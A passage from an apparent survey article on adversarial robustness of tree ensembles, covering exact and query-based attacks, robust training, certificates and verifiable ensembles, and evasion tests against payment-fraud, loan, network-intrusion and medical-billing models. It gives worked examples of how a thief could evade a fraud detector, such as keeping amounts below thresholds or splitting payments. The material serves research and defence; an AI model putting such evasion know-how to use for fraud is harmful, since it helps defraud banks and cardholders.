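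$$0.05\,p_2 + 0.10\,p_1 \le b, \qquad 0.067\,(1 - p_3) \le b .$$

Two trees leave only six regions to compare:

| Amount | Time since last payment | Total score | Largest scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 or more | under 10 minutes | 4 (fraud) | 0 |
| €600 or more | 10 minutes or more | 1 (fraud) | 0.067 |
| €400 to €600 | under 10 minutes | 4 (fraud) | 0.05 |
| €400 to €600 | 10 minutes or more | −1 (legitimate) | 0.067 |
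| Below €400 | under 10 minutes | −1 (legitimate) | 0.15 |
| Below €400 | 10 minutes or more | −6 (legitimate) | 0.15 |

The best attack is to spend just under €600 and wait four more minutes. Neither change is enough alone. A thief who wants to change as few features as possible can instead minimise $p_2 + (1 - p_3)$, which means cutting the amount to just under €400 and leaving the timing unchanged.

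Users can add constraints to rule out other impossible combinations. For instance, if a shop belongs to exactly one of several categories, one more equation stops the solver from assigning it to two.

Kantchelian and colleagues used this method on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified only 0.25% of the test images and their random forest 0.20%. But on 100 images that all seven models in the comparison classified correctly, the smallest changes were enough to fool these two, by every measure of change the researchers used. The comparison slightly favours two of the other models, a neural network and a support vector machine, because the researchers had no exact attack for them and may have missed smaller changes. But the ensembles also did worse than two linear models, for which the attack was exact.

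After a day, the solver hadn't finished searching for the best attack on the hardened ensemble, yet small changes spread over many features fool this ensemble more easily than the original. A longer search for the best attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more robust.

### Attacks that make a model look safe

Because exact attacks are slow, testers often use faster ones that query the model and search for a change to the input that fools it. Rajhans and Khawarev found that one popular attack of this kind makes boosted trees look much more robust than they are. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on phishing links and three network traffic datasets. For each attack, they calculated a robustness index, which is the model's average accuracy as the limit on changes rises from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

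| Data set | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Index, ZOO | Index, Square Attack | Index, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | Random forest | .977 | .915 | .793 | .805 |
| Phishing links | XGBoost | .981 | .980 | .362 | .653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | Random forest | .964 | .806 | .184 | .844 |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | XGBoost | .974 | .886 | .299 | .806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | .998 | .679 | .482 | .517 |
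| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | .998 | .973 | .460 | .516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | .998 | .654 | .492 | .619 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | .999 | .997 | .438 | .894 |

ZOO estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the model's loss changes. But a tree's output changes only in steps, at its thresholds, so ZOO usually measures a slope of zero and moves the features in a more or less random direction. Square Attack tries larger random changes within the limit and keeps those that raise the loss, so it doesn't need a slope. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels and searches for the boundary between them.

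On the phishing data, ZOO left XGBoost's index at .980, almost the same as its accuracy without an attack. Square Attack cut the index to .362 with 150 queries per case, below the roughly .5 that guessing would have scored, since half of the links are phishing links. Giving ZOO up to eight times as many queries per step, or ten times as many steps, made no difference to XGBoost on these data. ZOO had more success against the random forest, whose output changes in smaller jumps because it averages many trees.

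The figures in the table come from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the main comparison with five random seeds. XGBoost's index averaged .575 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack on the phishing data, with a standard deviation of .029, and the gap was at least .53 on the other three datasets. Other figures are less certain. Rajhans and Khawarev give the random forest's index under ZOO on UNSW-NB15 as .806 in one place and .949 in another. They also tested HopSkipJump on only 120 cases, compared with 300 for the other attacks.

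Retraining on altered examples helped where the model was weakest. Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack to create extra training data, equal to a quarter of the original set. XGBoost's index on the phishing data rose from .372 to .755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only .001. The random forest's index on the same data fell from .769 to .720.

All these attacks changed each feature separately, which can produce impossible records, such as one with a byte count too large for its number of packets. Real attackers have less freedom. But even Square Attack may miss a change that would work, so a high index under it does not guarantee that no such change exists.

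### Robust splits in XGBoost

Chen and colleagues built their robust training method into XGBoost by changing only how it scores splits. For each training example, XGBoost calculates how fast the loss changes as the score rises ($g_i$) and how fast that rate itself changes ($h_i$). Leaving aside a constant penalty for each extra leaf, a split into groups $L$ and $R$ then scores

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\big(\sum_L g_i\big)^2}{\sum_L h_i + \lambda} + \frac{\big(\sum_R g_i\big)^2}{\sum_R h_i + \lambda} - \frac{\big(\sum g_i\big)^2}{\sum h_i + \lambda}\right] ,$$

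where $\lambda$ discourages extreme leaf values. Here a higher score is better.

Suppose ten honest payments lie to the left of a threshold and ten frauds to the right, and the ensemble so far gives each a 50% chance of being fraud. With the usual loss for yes/no predictions, $g_i$ is 0.5 for an honest payment and −0.5 for a fraud, and $h_i$ is 0.25 for both. With $\lambda = 1$, the split scores 7.1. If six frauds cross to the left, the score falls to 1.4. The robust version of XGBoost calculates the score for the four arrangements described earlier and uses the lowest.

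The table shows the average L-infinity change that a search-based attack needed to fool each ensemble, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .964 | .978 | .215 | .411 |
| Diabetes | .773 | .786 | .060 | .139 |
| RNA sequences | .965 | .880 | .053 | .062 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | .760 | .709 | .014 | .022 |
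| Web spam | .992 | .983 | .024 | .049 |
| Handwritten digits | .980 | .980 | .072 | .373 |

On the digits, the attack needed changes five times as large, and accuracy stayed the same. On the RNA data, the attack needed changes only 16% larger, and the model made more than three times as many errors. Images may suit the method because most pixels in the digits are completely black or white, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold in between.

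The search sometimes missed much smaller changes. For an ordinary ensemble that distinguishes 2s from 6s, it found an average change of .168, but Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack needed only .064. Robust training still raised the change needed for the exact attack from .064 to .315. Chen and colleagues made some of the robust trees deeper to keep them accurate, which makes the ensembles even harder to read.

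Robust splitting accounts for an attacker when building every tree, which avoids a weakness in Kantchelian and colleagues' earlier hardening method. That method added altered examples after each round of boosting, so the first trees were trained without the examples from later rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that these early trees remained a weak point.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues adapted this kind of training to security in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021). They estimated the attacker's cost separately for each feature and direction, rather than setting one limit for all features, and used these estimates to decide which training examples could cross a split. A spammer can easily post more messages, for example, but would struggle to make an account older. In a case study on Twitter spam, their method raised the attacker's cost to 10.6 times that of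 evading a baseline model. It also gave higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than training with an L-infinity limit.

### Exact certificates for boosted stumps

A stump is a tree with a single split, so each stump's contribution to an ensemble's total depends on only one feature. An attacker with an L-infinity limit can choose the worst value of each feature separately, because changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can change. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) use this in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* to calculate exact robustness certificates quickly.

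Suppose a payment is for €450 and comes six minutes after the previous one. The thief can change the amount by up to €100 and the time by up to five minutes. Adding up the stumps for each feature gives these contributions:

| Feature | Contribution now | Other contributions within reach | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 3 (€400 to €500) | 1 (below €400), 2 (above €500) | 1 |
| Time | 2 (under 10 minutes) | −0.5 (10 minutes or more) | −0.5 |
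| Total | 5 | | 0.5 |

The worst total is still above zero, so no allowed change can get the payment through. The number of checks grows with the sum of the features' interval counts, not their product. Thirty features with 51 intervals each require at most 1,530 checks, although they form $10^{51}$ regions.

The same certificates are available for risk scores made of conditions on single features, since these are also ensembles of stumps. People can read an ensemble of stumps one feature at a time, like the additive models that doctors used to find the asthma pattern. Each feature has only one curve, though the curve may have many steps if there are hundreds of stumps.

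With deeper trees, the contributions no longer separate by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add up the scores. If the sum still gives the correct label, the input is certified as robust to the attack. If not, the result is inconclusive, because a single altered input might not be able to reach all of those leaves.

For example, suppose three trees each add 1 to the score of a fraudulent €500 payment, and the thief can change the amount by up to €150. The first tree subtracts 1 instead if the amount is below €400, and the second does so if it is above €600. The third doesn't use the amount. The thief can fool the first tree or the second but not both, so the lowest possible total is 1, and the model still detects the fraud. The bound assumes that both trees fail and gives −1.

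Andriushchenko and Hein trained ensembles to do well on these worst-case sums. The table compares the adversarial accuracy of their ensembles with that of ordinary boosted trees and Chen and colleagues' robust boosted trees. The results for the three types of tree ensemble come from a version of the exact attack.

| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary trees | Chen and colleagues' trees | Andriushchenko and Hein's trees | Andriushchenko and Hein's stumps |
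|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | .190 | .869 | .934 | .891 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | .448 | .597 | .643 | .682 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | .624 | .758 | .787 | .774 |
| Sandals and trainers (images) | 0.1 | .002 | .868 | .920 | .892 |

The bound is much closer to the exact result for models trained to do well on it. For the paper's robust trees, it was within half a percentage point on all eight two-class data sets tested, but for ordinary trees it was up to ten points too low.

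The stumps' adversarial accuracy was at most about four points below that of the robust trees and sometimes higher, so a team could choose the more readable ensemble without losing much accuracy under attack. On the RNA data, however, the stumps misclassified 11.2% of unaltered cases, compared with 6.9% for the robust trees and 3.4% for the ordinary trees.

### Ensembles that are easy to check

The bound fails when the attacker needs opposite changes to the same feature to fool two trees. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, prevent this by requiring different trees' thresholds on the same feature to differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. An attacker can then push the feature across a threshold in at most one of the trees. In the example above, the thresholds of €400 and €600 are too close, since they would have to be more than €300 apart.

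In such a "large-spread" ensemble, attacks on different trees don't conflict, so the attacker can combine them. A checker therefore only has to count how many trees an L-infinity attacker could fool one at a time. If 101 trees vote, the input is safe if that count is below 51.

Calzavara and colleagues start with an ordinary random forest, pick trees whose thresholds clash least, and move the remaining thresholds apart at random. They tested forests of 101 trees with up to six levels:

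| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | .99 | .99 | .62 to .72 | .94 |
| T-shirts and dresses (images) | 0.015 | .96 | .92 | .50 to .52 | .89 |
| Malware | 0.015 | .98 | .88 | .78 | .88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | .94 | .85 | .81 | .82 |

The ranges reflect cases that the checker for ordinary forests couldn't settle in one second. Even with two minutes per image, it left 168 of the digits unresolved after more than six hours in total. Checking the large-spread forest settled every image in 129 seconds.

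On malware, the restriction raised errors from 2 to 12 per 100. On web spam, it added nine errors per 100 and raised adversarial accuracy by only one percentage point. The values of $\varepsilon$ are also tiny, because larger ones leave little room for thresholds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and features scaled from 0 to 1, at most five trees can share a feature, so a data set with eight features allows at most 40 trees. Calzavara and colleagues chose data sets with at least 254 features.

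Boosting removes much of the loss in accuracy. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues changed the boosting software LightGBM so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to earlier ones. Against L-infinity attackers, the restricted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones on all three data sets. On web spam, at the highest attack strength, the restricted ensemble's adversarial accuracy was .96, while the checker could only place the ordinary ensemble's between .61 and .97. The restricted ensemble may therefore not have been much more robust, but its users would know how robust it was.

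Checking these ensembles is fast when the attacker can change each feature by up to a fixed amount (an L-infinity attacker). A single altered input can then reach the worst available leaf in every tree at once, so adding up the trees' worst cases gives the exact worst case for the ensemble. Checking is NP-hard again if the limit applies to the total change across all features, because the attacker must then choose which trees to target.

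### Properties that hold for every input

A certificate covers only one input, and the next payment may lie closer to a threshold. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues illustrate this with two test sets of ten points each that differ only slightly, yet the same tree has an adversarial accuracy of 70% on one and 40% on the other. They propose a stricter measure, resilience, which counts a test case only if the tree classifies it correctly under attack and an attacker couldn't change the prediction for any similar case. Both test sets score 40% on this measure.

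Other researchers look for weaknesses across the whole input space. Naik and colleagues ask whether two inputs that differ only in chosen features can receive very different scores. Choosing the customer's birthplace tests for discrimination, and choosing features that a thief can easily change tests for one kind of evasion. Their method estimates how many regions of the input space belong to at least one such pair, whereas earlier methods, they say, looked for a single pair.

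In the two-tree example, moving the first feature across one threshold can raise the score from −15 to 70, a change of 85. No other single crossing on that feature changes the score by more than 80, so two of the nine regions are sensitive at that level.

For larger ensembles, the program divides the problem into parts and samples from the results to estimate the count. The estimate is within 10% of the true count with at least 90% confidence. In tests on 3,194 problems from ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with three to six levels, the program solved 1,552, just under half, within half an hour each. The best competing program solved 721. The count gives every region the same weight, even though some contain thousands of customers and others none.

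It is also possible to build the desired properties into a model during training. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Yizheng Chen and colleagues describe five that a security team might want:

- Monotonicity: raising a given feature never lowers the score.
- Stability: changing a given feature by any amount can shift the score only up to a fixed limit.
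- High confidence: changing one easily altered feature can't get a confidently flagged case through.
- Redundancy: an attacker has to change features from more than one group to evade the model.
- Small neighbourhood: a small change to the input can cause only a limited change in the score.

Their classifier adds up the scores of logical rules, much as boosted trees add up the scores of leaves. One part of the training program adds rules to improve accuracy. Another part searches for an input that violates a property, adjusts the model to rule it out, and repeats until a verifier proves that no such input exists. A Twitter spam classifier with all five properties caught 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an XGBoost model with none of them, and its false-positive rate was 0.1% higher.

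### Whether a verified property explains anything

Analysts who use an ensemble usually rely on SHAP to show which features contributed to an alert. As with neural networks, an attack can shift the SHAP values without changing the prediction, and ZOO did this to XGBoost on the phishing data. To measure the shifts, Rajhans and Khawarev divided the average shift across all attack strengths by the shift at the strongest attack, then subtracted the result from 1. XGBoost scored .111, so its average shift was 89% of the shift at the strongest attack, and most of the shift happened even under weak attacks. The random forest scored .287, so its average shift was 71%.

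The index doesn't measure how large the shifts were, so a low score could come from changes too small to mislead an analyst. The scores are also weak evidence that random forests give more stable explanations. The forest scored higher in four of five runs on phishing, but in only three on one of the network data sets. On HIKARI-2021, the order reversed when Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack instead of ZOO.

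A verified property doesn't have this problem because it holds for every input, including altered ones. "A larger amount never lowers the score" is short enough for an investigator to remember. The investigator can use it to rule out that a thief got a payment through by spending more. With a stability property for birthplace, an auditor could be sure that a customer's birthplace shifts the score by no more than a stated amount, without reading any trees.

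But such a property doesn't explain why the bank declined a particular payment. Many different models can satisfy the same five properties. A lender that must give a refused applicant specific reasons can't do so by saying that higher debts never improve anyone's score. Properties are more useful to people who approve or audit a model than to those who must explain its individual decisions.

People can also learn something about an ensemble's robustness from its thresholds, without following any paths. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of their models for the digits 2 and 6. The robust ensemble placed nearly all of them between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of up to 0.3 could not push a completely black or white pixel across those thresholds. The ordinary ensemble had many thresholds close to 0 or 1, so an inspector could see from the plot alone that it would be easy to fool.

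With boosted stumps, the certificate can also serve as an explanation. The table for the €450 payment shows that the amount contributed 3 points and the timing 2. The table also shows that a thief could reduce these to 1 and −0.5, which would still leave the payment half a point above the limit. An investigator can use the first two numbers to explain the alert and the reduced ones to judge how easily a slightly different payment would have escaped it.

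## Tests on payments, network traffic and medical data

Most of the tests so far let an attacker change every feature by the same amount, which few real attackers can do. A thief chooses the amount of a payment but not what the cardholder bought last week, and a hacker chooses what to send to a server but not how the server replies. Such limits protect a model only if it relies on features that the attacker can't change.

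### How one change to a payment spreads

Banks usually judge a payment by both its own details and aggregates that combine it with earlier payments on the same card, such as the total spent in the past week. Suppose a card's owner made payments of €20, €30, €30 and €40 this week. A thief then steals the card and wants to spend €480 but could settle for €180.

| Feature | If the thief spends €480 | If the thief spends €180 |
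|---|---|---|
| Amount | €480 | €180 |
| Total for the week | €600 | €300 |
| Average payment this week | €120 | €60 |
| Amount divided by the owner's average (€30) | 16 | 6 |

The thief can lower four features by changing one number, but can't lower them separately. On this card, a payment of €480 can't occur with a weekly average of €60. An L-infinity attack can change each feature independently, so it can produce records that no payment could create.

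Aggregates also make it harder to hide fraud by splitting a payment, a tactic that *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) gives as an example of evasion. If the thief makes three payments of €160, each looks less unusual than a single payment of €480. But after the third, the weekly total is €600 again, and the card has seven payments instead of five. The bank may stop the third payment, but by then the thief has spent €320.

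A thief who can see the card's history can plan around the aggregates. Carminati, Santini and colleagues studied this in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, using about a million real bank transfers and added synthetic frauds. Their attacker has infected the customer's device with malware and collected a month of past transfers. The attacker trains a substitute fraud detector, tests possible transfers on it, and sends only those that it classifies as legitimate. Between 60% and 100% of the frauds evaded the real detector, depending on which one was attacked. Knowing more about the real detector helped little unless the attacker knew everything about it.

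### Feedzai's training method

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) built these knock-on effects into training in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. They did the work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, using about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Their model was an ensemble of boosted trees. Experts had designed about 250 of its candidate features for a production system.

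The attacker in this experiment changes only raw features, and the program then updates the aggregates. If a payment falls from 100 to 50, for example, an hourly total of 1,200 becomes 1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder to handle because it affects which earlier payments fall within the hour. For a busy shop, where one payment makes little difference, the program looks up the average total at the new time. For a single card, it estimates the new values with a regression model. Melo and colleagues dropped the aggregates that these models estimated badly.

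They also gave each change a cost, after interviewing fraud experts:

| Change | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The program attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, trained the model further on the altered payments, and then attacked the updated model. It repeated this until performance levelled off. At each step of an attack, it tried changing every feature and kept the change that worked best.

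Melo and colleagues measured the share of frauds that a model caught, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42 without an attack. Moderate attacks reduced its performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. The robust models resisted the attacks much better and lost only 4% to 7% of their performance on unaltered payments.

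As with single trees, the best training depended on how strong the attack was. A model trained against attacks costing at most 30, too little to change the card, resisted small attacks better than models trained against stronger attacks. The costs are illustrative, and training and testing used the same ones. The attacker could also see the model's score for each attempt and didn't lose a card when an attempt failed.

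### What other fraud experiments measured

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that a thief could learn how a detector behaves by making test payments, but that the bank would block some of the cards used. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that learns from such attempts through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more reward. Each payment that gets through earns a reward.

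They tested it on synthetic payments against a random forest and a neural network. Each model missed just under 20% of ordinary frauds. Some aggregates described the customer's history and others the history of the shop's card terminal. The table shows the share of the attacker's payments that got through, averaged over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts.

| What the attacker controls | Forest, first 300 | Forest, first 4,000 | Network, first 300 | Network, first 4,000 |
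|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and all aggregates | .15 | .75 | .72 | .89 |
| Payment and customer aggregates | .12 | .53 | .64 | .91 |
| Payment and terminal aggregates | .32 | .74 | .79 | .92 |
| Payment only | .24 | .28 | .80 | .97 |

When the attacker controlled only the payment, 28% of attempts got past the forest, hardly more than the 26% that succeeded with randomly chosen values. The same restriction did not protect the neural network. Even when the attacker controlled everything, learning to get past the forest took a long time, and few thieves have thousands of cards to practice with.

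The forest did worse on real card payments, where at least 64% of the first 4,000 attempts got through. But those payments came from the public data set with the anonymous features V1 to V28, so the researchers had to choose at random which features the attacker controlled.

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same card data to attack a logistic regression model. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%, and 34 of the 36 successful attacks also worked against a random forest. In the paper's example, the attack lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and shifted each of the 28 anonymous features by about 2.2. A thief can't set those features directly, and there may be no real payment that would produce all of those values.

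Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, attacked an XGBoost model that they had trained on part of a data set of 1,000 German loan applications. Standard attack software failed every time because it was set up for a model that rejected applications with a risk score above 0.5, but this model's threshold was 0.192. After they corrected the threshold, the attack succeeded on all 82 risky applications that the model had caught in the test data, even when the applicant couldn't change four of the 20 features, including age and credit history.

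A 100% success rate is less impressive when the attacker can change 16 of 20 answers, which is enough to describe a different borrower. One application passed after a single change, from having a current account with a small balance to having none. If that account was with the lender, the lender could check the answer immediately.

Cartella and colleagues also submitted 44 altered frauds to a fraud-detection system in use. The system automatically accepted six of them and gave 35 a lower risk score than their originals. The researchers disclosed nothing about the type of model or what they had changed.

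Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much a test's rules can affect its result. In their loan data, the monthly instalment must match the amount, interest rate and length of the loan. An attack that changes these separately creates an invalid record, which a lender could reject before it reaches the model. Many tests run such an attack and then discard the invalid records. Zeng and colleagues compared this approach with an attack that corrects the record after every step, and with one that also leaves unchanged any feature the attacker can't control. The table shows how many valid records changed a neural network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

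| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records corrected during the attack | Corrected, and only controllable features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the usual test made the network look almost impossible to evade, but a better attack could fool it thousands of times. Restricting attackers to features they could control didn't help, because borrowers supply some of the information the network relied on most. On the online payment data, the same restriction removed nearly all the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those that predict fraud.

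They didn't run the corrected attacks on XGBoost. On the online payments, it ranked last of three models before they discarded the invalid records and first afterwards. Neither ranking shows how it would fare against an attacker who produces only valid records.

Adversarial training was the best defence for the network on the three data sets in the table. However, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) found that it helped credit models most when the test used the same family of attacks as the training.

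### Disguising known network attacks

A network detector usually examines flows, which summarize connections between two computers using measurements such as how long the connection lasted and how many packets went each way. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public data set of harmless and malicious traffic. Two were tree ensembles (a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300), and two were neural networks (a small convolutional network and a small transformer).

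Each flow had 82 features. Zaro let the attacker change 42 of them, mainly those describing the size and timing of what the attacker sent. The attacker couldn't change the server's replies or the flags that the network protocol sets. Zaro measured changes on a logarithmic scale, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 let the attacker roughly double or halve a typical feature, and 0.5 allowed about a fivefold change. Zaro treats the larger limit as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

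Every detector had a threshold intended to flag 1% of harmless flows. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows each detector caught. For altered flows, it gives the lowest percentage across all the attacks.

| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Known attacks, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Unseen kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 76.2 |
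| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 66.7 | 22.8 |

A weak attack doesn't explain the tree ensembles' results. One of the searches tried values on both sides of the trees' thresholds. Zaro also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack on up to 200 flows of each kind in each of five runs. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the exact attack proved that at least 98.8% of the flows could not evade the forest through any allowed change, and at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost. Across all runs, it found 55 successful evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

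Many of the altered flows in the main test were impossible, for example because the bytes per second didn't equal the total bytes divided by the duration. Zaro repeated most of the attacks with eight such relationships enforced, and the tree ensembles' results hardly changed. Even then, some of the flows may be impossible to produce with real packets.

### Missing new kinds of attack

For the last column of the table, Zaro removed one kind of attack from the training data, retrained the detectors, and tested them on the missing kind. The average hides large differences:

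| Kind of attack left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from one source | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Flood from many sources | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |

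The last two rows are unreliable because each run tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks. The other results can also depend on which flows a detector trains on. The forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs but only about a quarter in the other three.

A detector can withstand changes to a known attack and still miss a new one, because the new attack may look nothing like it. For example, a tree with a single split might flag any flow of more than 1,000 packets a second. It would still flag a flood of 5,000 packets a second if the attacker halved the rate, so the tree has a certificate against that change. But it would classify a password-guessing program that sends 20 packets a second as harmless, even if the attacker did nothing to hide it. The certificate doesn't apply to that program because it covers only flows similar to the flood.

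Robustness didn't show which tree ensemble to choose either. The forest and XGBoost were equally robust at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but the forest caught almost twice as many of the unseen attacks.

Zaro also tested two detectors trained only on harmless traffic, to see whether they would flag unfamiliar traffic. They caught 10.5% and 4.6% of the attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector flags an attack only if it looks stranger than about 99% of harmless flows, and many harmless flows look strange. XGBoost had the same problem with unseen port scans. Its AUC was .949 because it ranked most scans above most harmless flows, but it caught only about 10% of the scans because the rest did not rank above the most suspicious 1% of harmless flows.

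The gap remained when Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic. It also appeared in a second data set, where the forest caught 99.8% of altered known attacks and 83.3% of unseen kinds, while XGBoost caught 99.1% and 71.0%.

### Why these trees resisted when others didn't

Other researchers have found tree ensembles easy to evade. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) reports an attack that cut a random forest's accuracy on the German loan data from 72% to 45% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, compared with 70% for approving every applicant.

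*Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that small changes to network traffic can fool random forests used to detect botnets, which are groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. An infected computer can send longer flows with more packets and bytes without changing what it does. Removing those features from the model would stop this, but would also make it less accurate when nobody is trying to fool it.

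Zaro's attacker could change similar features, but the trees also used 40 others. Zaro suggests that many of their splits used the server's replies and protocol flags, but didn't test this. The threshold probably helped too, since an altered flow had to look less suspicious than the top 1% of harmless traffic, and the ensembles separated the two classes almost perfectly before the attack. That separation may be partly due to the data, because nearly identical flows from the same attack appeared in both the training and test sets. When Zaro split the data by time, robustness fell slightly, to 98.5% for the forest and 98.2% for XGBoost.

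The results are compatible because an ensemble can be easy to evade when an attacker controls the features it depends on and hard to evade otherwise. A bank or network operator can't assume that either result from another system applies to its own.

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a defence for forests that have to use easily altered features. They train a first forest and record the share of its trees that classify each network flow as malicious. A second forest then learns to predict these shares instead of yes/no labels. If 69 of 100 trees classify a flow as malicious, its new label is 0.69. They report that the second forest was more robust to attack and, without an attack, at least comparable in accuracy. The idea comes from defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke for neural networks. Apruzzese and colleagues call that attack unrealistic, because anyone with the control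 over a detector that it requires could do more serious damage.

### False medical records

Patients normally want a correct diagnosis, but a clinic may earn more if an insurer's model rates its patients as sicker than they are. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues identified billing as a likely target for attacks. Clinics already have some choice over the codes they use to describe a patient, and some choose the ones that pay best.

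This resembles payment fraud. The clinic can add a diagnosis to its own records but can't easily change a result held by an outside laboratory. It has a reason to alter only unjustified claims, and it alters them to get them approved. Because diagnoses are yes/no features, the threat model should limit how many the clinic can falsify.

Suppose an insurer's tree approves a heart scan if the record mentions chest pain. A dishonest clinic can add chest pain to any record, so robust training would give a split on chest pain little value and might use an outside laboratory result instead. This makes fraud harder but could also hurt honest patients, because chest pain is a good reason for a scan. If a false record is identical to an honest one, no tree can tell them apart, so the insurer has to check with the patient or audit the clinic.

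### Measurement error

Medical data can be wrong even without an attacker, because blood pressure readings vary and staff sometimes type the wrong number. Robust training can help by choosing thresholds with fewer patients near them, but it is designed for the worst possible error, while real errors are often random.

The San Diego heart-attack tree classified patients as high-risk if their systolic blood pressure was 91 or below. Suppose that readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, and treat the readings as continuous. A patient whose true pressure is 95 gets a reading of 91 or below with a probability of

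$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{91-95}{5}\right) = \Phi(-0.8) \approx 21\% ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For a patient at 101, the probability is about 2%. Robust training with a limit of 5 treats the first patient as certain to cross the threshold and the second as completely safe. With a limit of 10, it treats both as certain to cross.

It also assumes that every measurement can be wrong in the most harmful direction at once. If five independent readings each have a 10% chance of crossing their thresholds, all five cross in only one of 100,000 cases. A trainer who knows how large the errors usually are could average over them when scoring a split, counting 79% of the patient at 95 on one side and 21% on the other.

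Repeating a measurement can also help. The average of four independent readings has half the error of one, which cuts the first patient's risk of misclassification from 21% to about 5%. Repetition doesn't help if the device always reads 5 too low, or if a clinic enters the same false diagnosis four times. The device's constant error is closer to what robust training prepares for, although it shifts every patient's reading in the same direction.

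There is little evidence on trees for either problem. GROOT's large gain on breast cancer came from a test in which samples from both classes could be changed, which suits measurement error better than fraud. But the change of 0.1 in that test was probably in each feature's own units. The smoothness of the cell nuclei varies by only about 0.11 across all the tumours, so a change of 0.1 would be far larger than a plausible measurement error.

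*MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest* (2022) uses public breast and heart data. Its method uses a logic solver to check whether any change within a given limit would alter a forest's prediction. If none would, the method raises the limit on the features that the solver's proof depended on and repeats the check. This can show how close a patient is to a different prediction, but not how likely a real error is to cause one. Neither this study nor the GROOT tests based their limits on the known errors of medical instruments or used billing records.

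The medical tests of GROOT used single trees of depth four, but the payment and network experiments in this section include no results for a single interpretable tree. Their results for tree-based models all come from random forests or boosted ensembles.

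## What an interpretable model tells the attacker

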